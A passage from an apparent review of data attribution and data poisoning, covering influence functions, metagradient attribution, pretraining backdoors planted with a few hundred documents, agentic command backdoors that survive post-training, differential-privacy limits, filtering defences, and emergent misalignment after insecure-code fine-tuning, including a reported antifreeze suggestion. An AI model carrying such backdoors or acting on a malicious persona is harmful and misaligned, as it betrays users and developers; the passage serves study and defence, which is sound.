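The result depends heavily on retraining only the top layer, which makes the problem convex, like the digit classifier for which the influence formula was most accurate. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would also erase the attack, because every altered value rounds to its original. The experiment is better evidence of how sensitive a fitted layer can be than of what a real attacker could do.

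### Where the estimates go wrong

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the formula on larger networks, with every layer trainable. They removed training images one at a time, retrained each time from the already trained network, and compared the actual changes in loss with the formula's estimates. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the estimates put the training images in the right order of influence and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one.

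| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images, so small differences mean little, but the decline with depth is clear. The correlation also depended on the training method. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

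On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but the comparison was in doubt. When they trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images changed by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch into five parts. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A real network's loss has many minima, and retraining from fresh random parameters can end in a different one. In practice, researchers add a constant to H so that they can invert it, which has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the current parameters. Most training also stops before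 it reaches a minimum, so a retrained network differs partly because it has had more training. These three differences explained most of the mismatch on every task they tested. The other two parts, the errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence estimates accurately describe how a network's parameters would change if one example lost its weight while the network kept its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. That can be enough to find mislabelled examples, but not to predict what a newly trained network would do. *Delta-Influence* reports that leading versions of the method often fail to trace a network's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it.

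### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), from Mądry's group, replaces the formula with an exact calculation. It computes the metagradient of the loss on a test image with respect to the weights of all the training examples. The method needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the test loss, then passes the gradient back to the parameters from before that step. It therefore needs the parameters from every step in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues save only some of the training states. They divide the run into k segments, save the state at the start of each, and divide each segment again in the same way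 when they replay it. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, this means storing about 40 states and doing as much computation as five training runs.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the network many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the metagradient gives a straight-line estimate of a curved relationship. Removing random subsets is an easier test than removing the subset that does the most damage.

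Each test prediction needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as long as training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to study many predictions. Because differentiation is linear, a single backward calculation can measure how every training example affects any weighted sum of test losses. A few well-chosen sums are enough to approximate each example's influence on every prediction.

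Engstrom and colleagues lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%). They could set the altered pixels to any valid value and change the labels too, so the changes were not invisible. The resulting accuracy was lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the unaltered images. The attack also worked on training routines it wasn't designed for. When they trained a network on the same poisoned set with an ordinary routine, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

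*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Koh and Liang's experiment. The researchers trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with no frozen layers. For a given test image and target class, they used an improved influence estimate to find the 100 most influential training images and altered them slightly by projected gradient descent. They then repeated the last of ten training passes with the altered images. They did this for 200 test images, with each of the ten classes as the target. The target's probability rose in every run, and the network chose the target in 37% of runs, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because one of the ten targets was always the class the network already predicted, so the attack changed the prediction to the target in about 30% of the other runs. Random noise of the same maximum size had much less effect.

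Koh and Liang had flipped the predictions for nearly every test image by altering ten of 1,800 training images, a larger fraction than 100 of 45,000. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but such attacks seem to be harder when the whole network is trained. Their effects may also fade. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion has reliable effects only on images, and that its effects shrink with longer training in transformers and language models.

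Exact metagradients can also fail. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through the 30,518 training steps, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. This is beyond what the usual 32-bit number format can hold, and 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. When the researchers limited the gradient's size, the scores stayed finite, but their correlation with the results of actual retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

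The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters. A correct slope is useful only if the curve is smooth enough to stay close to that slope for some distance, and long training runs seem to make the curve rough. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found a similar pattern in related methods, whose error depended mainly on the step size and the length of the run. MAGIC's near-perfect results are therefore probably typical of smooth training routines, not of training in general.

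### Telling the data's effect from the seed's

Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Two networks trained on identical data with different seeds give different answers to some test images. If someone alters a training image, retrains with a new seed and sees a changed answer, the new seed may have caused the change instead of the altered image.

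Ilyas and Engstrom write the problem as an equation. Let w stand for the training data, f(w) for the trained network's output, and g(w) for a prediction of that output from the data alone. Averaged over seeds,

E[(g(w) − f(w))²] = (g(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

The first term on the right is the error in predicting the average network, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed and every other source of randomness makes this variation zero. Any difference between two runs must then come from the data, and MAGIC measures the effect of the data in this way.

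The alternative is to train many networks with and without the example and compare the averages. This takes a lot of computation when the effect is small. Suppose the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one training image raises the average loss by 0.01. Even with 800 networks trained on each version of the data, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.005, so the effect would be only two standard errors.

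The two methods also measure different things. Fixing the seed shows what the example did in one particular run, but in a long run this may reveal little, if anything, about what it would do in the next. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, and the rankings of individual blocks barely correlated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns in the type of text did repeat. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved an average of 0 out of 200 test problems across three seeds, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

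An attacker who doesn't control the seed needs an effect that persists when the seed changes. Koh and Liang largely avoided this problem by training only the top layer, which is a convex problem and so has no separate local minima that different seeds could lead to. At every stage of their attack, Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy on a new network with fresh random parameters and newly shuffled data, so the fall to 78% doesn't depend on a lucky seed.

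### Random errors compared with chosen ones

Networks tolerate many random mistakes in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. The network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If labels are drawn at random from the ten digits, 100 of them will include about ten of each. Adding one clean label brings the correct digit up to about 11. Only about 11% of the labels are right, but the correct digit is still the most common label, and with enough data the network can learn to predict it. The errors pull the parameters in conflicting directions and mostly cancel, as random pixel noise does in a linear classifier. Rolnick and colleagues found that training with noisier labels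 required more data, and that networks could still learn when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse.

Chosen changes don't cancel out, because the attacker selects them to shift the model in the same direction. Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points by altering 2.5% of the training set. The comparison with digits isn't exact, since photographs are harder to classify and the attack changed the pictures as well as the labels, but the gap is very large. Chosen changes also do more damage than random ones outside image classification. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a defender who disturbs a machine's recorded signals so that an intruder can't learn an accurate model of the machine. Over 30 training runs, disturbances chosen with gradients caused larger errors in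 the intruder's model than random noise of equal average size. They still worked when applied to only a quarter of the samples recorded while the machine was adjusting to a new state.

Label noise can harm a network even when its accuracy stays high. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, fitting labels of which 10% were wrong made a network vulnerable to tiny changes in its inputs.

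Influence estimates can help find such errors. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking emails one by one. Starting with the emails that most influenced the model repaired the dataset in fewer checks than starting with the emails the model fit worst or choosing emails at random. The filter was a linear classifier, so the estimates could be expected to be reliable.

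### Small shifts to every training image

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that adversarial training also protects a network when an attacker has slightly changed every training image and left the labels correct.

The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that the attacker has moved each image x to x + δ, with δ no larger than ε. Adversarial training on the altered set minimises the highest loss anywhere within ε of x + δ. The original image x lies inside that region, because moving back by δ reaches it. Therefore

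max over |r| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ + r, y) ≥ L(θ, x, y).

Adversarial training minimizes the left side, averaged over the training set. The same average of the right side is the ordinary loss on the clean images, which the network never received. If the left average is small, the right average must be too.

The problem that Tsipras and colleagues designed shows how training can fail without this protection. Its robust feature x₁ agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the average of its 10,000 weak features is about 0.03 times the label. Suppose an attacker moves every weak feature in the training set by 0.06 against the label, which changes the average to about −0.03 times the label. A classifier with ordinary training learns to predict the label with the opposite sign to the average, so it gets almost every unaltered test input wrong. A classifier with adversarial training at a limit of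 0.06 can't rely on the average, since a permitted change can reverse its sign, so it relies on x₁ and gets 95% of test inputs right.

Tao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for real networks, arguing that adversarial training keeps them from relying too heavily on non-robust features, which the attacker uses. In their experiments on standard image datasets, adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to six different attacks.

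The guarantee holds only if the ε used in training is at least as large as the attacker's shifts, and the defender may not know how large those are. The network also loses some accuracy on clean images, as is usual with this kind of training. Since the inequality concerns the average loss on clean training images, it doesn't rule out an attack that leaves that average unchanged but changes the prediction for one chosen test image. It also doesn't cover changes like those of Engstrom and colleagues, who altered a few images by any amount.

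### What theory bounds

For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues' stability bound is 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, where L is the limit on the steepness of the loss and n is the number of training images. The bound can be applied to the dog and fish experiment, where the trained layer was a linear classifier of features and L can be as large as the length of the feature vector. If that length is 10 and the step sizes add up to 10, the bound for 1,800 images is about 1.1. A two-class classifier changes its answer once the loss on an image passes 0.69, so the bound does not rule out one altered image flipping a confident prediction. With 1.8 million images the bound would be 0.001, and only a prediction already on the borderline could change. This agrees with Koh and Liang's expectation that larger training sets are harder to attack.

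For whole networks, whose losses aren't convex, Hardt and colleagues proved a bound for losses between 0 and 1 when step t has a size of at most c/t. Apart from constants, it grows as

T^(q/(q+1)) / n,

where T is the number of steps, and q is c times a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If the loss curves sharply, q is large and the bound approaches T/n. With one example per step, this reaches 1 after a single pass through the data, and a bound of 1 says nothing about a loss that can't exceed 1. Most training also uses step sizes that shrink more slowly than the theorem requires. For deep networks, then, the theory permits almost anything, which leaves experiments like those of Rosser and colleagues as the main evidence.

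Another approach is to certify one training run. Sosnin and colleagues compute a limit on how far any poisoning within a stated set could move the result. The limit is always valid but may be too loose, so failing to certify a model doesn't mean an attack exists. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers and covers both slightly changing a few examples and replacing them. It assumes the order of the training examples stays fixed, so its answer applies to that order, not to the average over seeds.

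Feldman (2020) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that making a learning algorithm as stable as possible can reduce its accuracy. He defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the model labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is left out. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was trained on it.

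Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a large number of rare kinds of example that each appear once or twice. Suppose that one photograph in a training set of n shows a kind of bird that none of the others show. The label may be a mistake or the bird a freak that will never appear again, and then learning it gains nothing. But it may also belong to a rare species that makes up about 1/n of all future photographs. The algorithm can't tell which from one picture. Feldman showed that an algorithm that doesn't fit such single examples has an expected error above the best possible by at least

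τ × (number of single examples it gets wrong),

where τ is the average future frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If τ is 1/(2n) and a fifth of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, getting all of them wrong costs ten percentage points of accuracy. The result assumes that the common kinds don't reveal the labels of the rare ones.

Strong stability prevents this kind of fitting. If replacing an example can change the expected error on it by no more than 0.1, then training on a rare bird can raise the chance of labelling it correctly by only about ten percentage points. A model therefore needs some sensitivity to single examples to be accurate on rare cases. The theorem doesn't require the kind of sensitivity that Koh and Liang found, where changing one picture altered the answer for ordinary photographs of dogs and fish, which were well represented in the training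 set.

Another of Koh and Liang's experiments comes closer to what Feldman describes. They trained a linear classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the classifier made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient. The classifier had no other evidence about children, so it could hardly have learned anything about them without depending on each of the four.

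## A few hundred poisoned documents in a language model's pretraining data

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Most of its training is pretraining, which uses billions or trillions of tokens that developers collect largely from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker may be able to add training documents without access to the developer's systems. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

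Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data the attacker controlled. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, since poisoning 0.1% of a trillion tokens would take a billion poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

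### The same number of documents at every size

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination of model size, dataset size and poison count with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

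The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

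With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

of the training data. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, it is 0.0035%. The percentage fell more than twentyfold and the attack worked about equally well.

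"Near-constant" is slightly stronger than these figures alone support. The number of poisoned documents needed was between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without these figures showing it. Better evidence is that, with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after training on about the same number of them. The results clearly show that the number needed does not grow in proportion to the training data.

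### Rate, order and later training

Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when many came in the same batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. The amount of clean text it had already trained on made little difference. Copies taken a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end all learned the switch from about four fully poisoned batches. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

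Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these runs, the number needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. The step size had a much larger effect, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The researchers also taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and again the amount of clean data made hardly any difference. But if all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed nearly all of their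 effect.

### A backdoor that survived post-training

Before release, developers put a pretrained model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive this. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, first by fine-tuning on good answers, then by training on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

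For each of about 1,000 prompts, they drew 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the command. They tried one trigger that can occur in ordinary requests and one that normal text never contains. The final agents gave these results:

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single response | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single response |
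|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is for an attacker who gets 32 tries. On a single try, the largest model issued the command about half the time. Successes with the rare trigger were concentrated on a few prompts. If every response had had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

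The figures are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered, with one style giving 3.2% and another 92.7%. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command, so the backdoor was real. Ordinary tests would have missed it, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

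The lowest poison rate with any effect was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. At that rate, the largest model was given prompts with the rare trigger and sampled 32 times on each. It issued the command at least once for 1.4% of the prompts, and in 0.07% of individual responses. This result comes from one training run. In another run with 20 times as much poison, the attack succeeded slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts. It never succeeded in five runs with 250 documents.

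### Whether the two results agree

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, and attack success stayed level. Hu and colleagues also kept the total amount of data fixed, so the percentage of poisoned documents stayed constant too, and attack success rose with model size. Both results make sense if larger models learn more from each poisoned document and extra clean data slightly weakens the attack, since these two effects would roughly cancel out when the model and the data grow together.

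The main experiment by Hu and colleagues therefore can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters. They also ran a comparison that could have shown this, in which they put 50,000 poisoned documents into datasets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three model sizes. The rare trigger worked on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. With one run per size and no visible trend, these results don't answer the question either.

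Their failures with 250 documents don't contradict the earlier result either, because their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, and the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. A few hundred documents may be enough for one behaviour and far too few for another, even if the size of the dataset hardly matters for either.

The findings on post-training are harder to reconcile. Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia model some training meant to imitate safety training, and the language switch almost disappeared. But that training had the model answer German questions in English, which is nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, whereas the post-training that Hu and colleagues used did not involve the planted command.

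Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a 0.1% poison rate, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. The trends may differ because a preference can affect answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning changes, while a triggered behaviour stays unused during fine-tuning. The rise with size may not hold for every kind of poisoning.

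### Why clean data does not dilute a rare pattern

A language model learns what tends to follow a given piece of text. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which gibberish always follows a trigger found nowhere else. Gibberish would still follow every occurrence of the trigger if the training data had a billion more clean documents. If the 250 documents instead gave a false answer to a question that clean documents answer correctly 100,000 times, only about 0.25% of the answers would be false.

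In a batch of B examples, a poisoned example has a weight of 1/B in the average gradient, however large the dataset is. Adding clean data spaces out the steps that include poisoned examples but doesn't make those steps smaller. Poisoned examples all push the parameters towards the same response, whereas the effects of random label errors mostly cancel out. Training on clean text without the trigger does little to counter the response directly, but it can still weaken the response by changing parameters that both use, which would explain the slow decline in Pythia.

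Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same user name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without that instruction, with other user names or none in the requests, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the original name and never when it didn't. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

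In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so the training can attach German to the task. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name to account for it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves it at 3%. The experiment agreed, since replacing all the clean lists with general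 instructions gave no German at all.

Dilution did eventually appear in these experiments, once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. The percentage of poisoned data also matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows C·rᵃ, where r is the poison rate. If the loss is smooth, a should be 2, because the parameters move in proportion to r, as in the influence formula, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement. The exponents for their models were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, but the damage still depended on the poison rate.

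### A guarantee for one record

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Its purpose is to protect the people described in the data, but the same limit applies to a record that an attacker wrote. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible trained models,

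P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the size of a perturbation, and the probabilities come from the randomness in training. This definition covers every possible outcome, including "the model has the backdoor", whereas stability limits the change in expected loss. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe the usual way to satisfy the definition. At each step, the algorithm shrinks the gradient of any example if it is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the batch's average gradient.

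For k changed records, one can change them one at a time and apply the guarantee at each step. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) used this argument to prove that an attacker with k poisoned items can do only limited damage. But the factor e^ε multiplies at every step and becomes e^(kε), while δ grows to

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters that Google pretrained privately from the start, shows how quickly the guarantee fades. According to the VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that training on clean data would produce a certain backdoor by chance once in a million runs. The guarantee then limits its probability as follows:

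| Sequences changed | Factor e^(2k) | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | none (the formula gives more than 100%) |
| 250 | about 10²¹⁷ | none |

When 13 or more sequences change, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee would not rule out even an outcome that clean training could never produce. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would fill at least 410 sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee limits the factor to 7.4 for one changed sequence. Keeping the same limit for 250 changed sequences would require an ε of 0.008, which would take far more noise or far more data.

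An attack may still fail when the guarantee is empty. Jagielski and colleagues found that shrinking the gradients greatly weakened existing poisoning attacks, even without the noise needed for a formal guarantee. They then designed an attack that shrinking affected much less. Private training may make poisoning harder in practice, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker who knows it is being used.

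### What private training costs

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

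The VaultGemma team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma also used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2, so privacy isn't its only difference from newer models. The privacy protection seems to work. When the team prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages, they found no case in which it reproduced the rest, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

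The loss is especially large for facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI that it had never seen. They then had the model write articles on those AI topics and checked the claims. On average, 32.9% of the claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times. This loss is hard to avoid because the algorithm treats a rare fact and a rare trigger in the same way. Feldman's theorem about rare examples leads to the same conclusion.

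### Filtering and other defences

Developers already filter web text heavily. Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to web pages and followed them through an open data pipeline. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages containing those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Since only 3.4% of pages had comment sections, a random attempt would succeed about 0.13% of the time, and an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Automated posting could overcome this obstacle. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not detecting the poison.

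If the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, an attacker can overcome even a good filter by supplying more of them. A filter that catches 90% still lets 250 through if 2,500 reach it. Detectors built to find unusual text have caught a much smaller share on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them, along with a language model acting as a judge, on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations caught none. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning could survive filtering even when the defender knew the method and the target. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues also suggest that a developer who tested the poisoned examples alone could find them harmless and then create the backdoor by mixing in clean data.

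Rewriting the training text with another language model looks more promising, at least against crude attacks. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, the behaviour Souly and colleagues had planted, but about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. They also suggested treating comments separately from a page's main text and comparing copies of the page from different dates, but did not test either measure.

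Training against a backdoor works well if the developer can guess the behaviour. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 corrective examples reduced the success rate of the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. General post-training did not remove the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, and they regard checks on the agent's actions as the more practical defence. A developer does not need to know the trigger to confine an agent to a sealed-off part of the computer or to require a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well these measures work, and they would not help against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes.

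## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a language model's behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that none of the training examples show, whereas a poisoned document usually contains the behaviour the attacker wants, such as gibberish after a trigger. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment ("misaligned" describes a model whose behaviour conflicts with what people want from it). *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

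The test questions were ordinary ones, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. The model answered a complaint about a husband by suggesting muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the better estimate because, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

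### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time. The second kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it also gave almost no misaligned answers.

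Each of the 6,000 requests in the insecure dataset differs from its counterpart in the classroom dataset by only a sentence or two. The replies, which the model learns to write, are identical. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the classroom version write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure version. The added wording therefore changes what else the model learns, without stopping it from learning to write insecure code.

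Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, offers an explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Fine-tuning adjusts the character of the assistant that the model plays. An assistant that is honest about everything except Python code would be a very odd character, and pretraining text contains hardly any like it. A generally malicious character is much more familiar, and it would also write the insecure code in the training replies. If the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would write those replies too, so training on them is unlikely to change the character.

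The classroom wording doesn't remove the problem completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset, then put the usual test questions inside a message about preparing material for a class. The rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message. The rate reached only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so the effect varies even between closely related models.

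### Which models become misaligned

Betley and colleagues saw less misalignment in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none in GPT-4o mini unless the question asked for code. They also found some misalignment in open models, and The Decoder names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as one of them in *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, they counted a model as misaligned only if fine-tuning on insecure code made it significantly worse than fine-tuning on secure code did. GPT-4o was misaligned by this standard. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned with both random seeds. Three others were misaligned with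 one seed.

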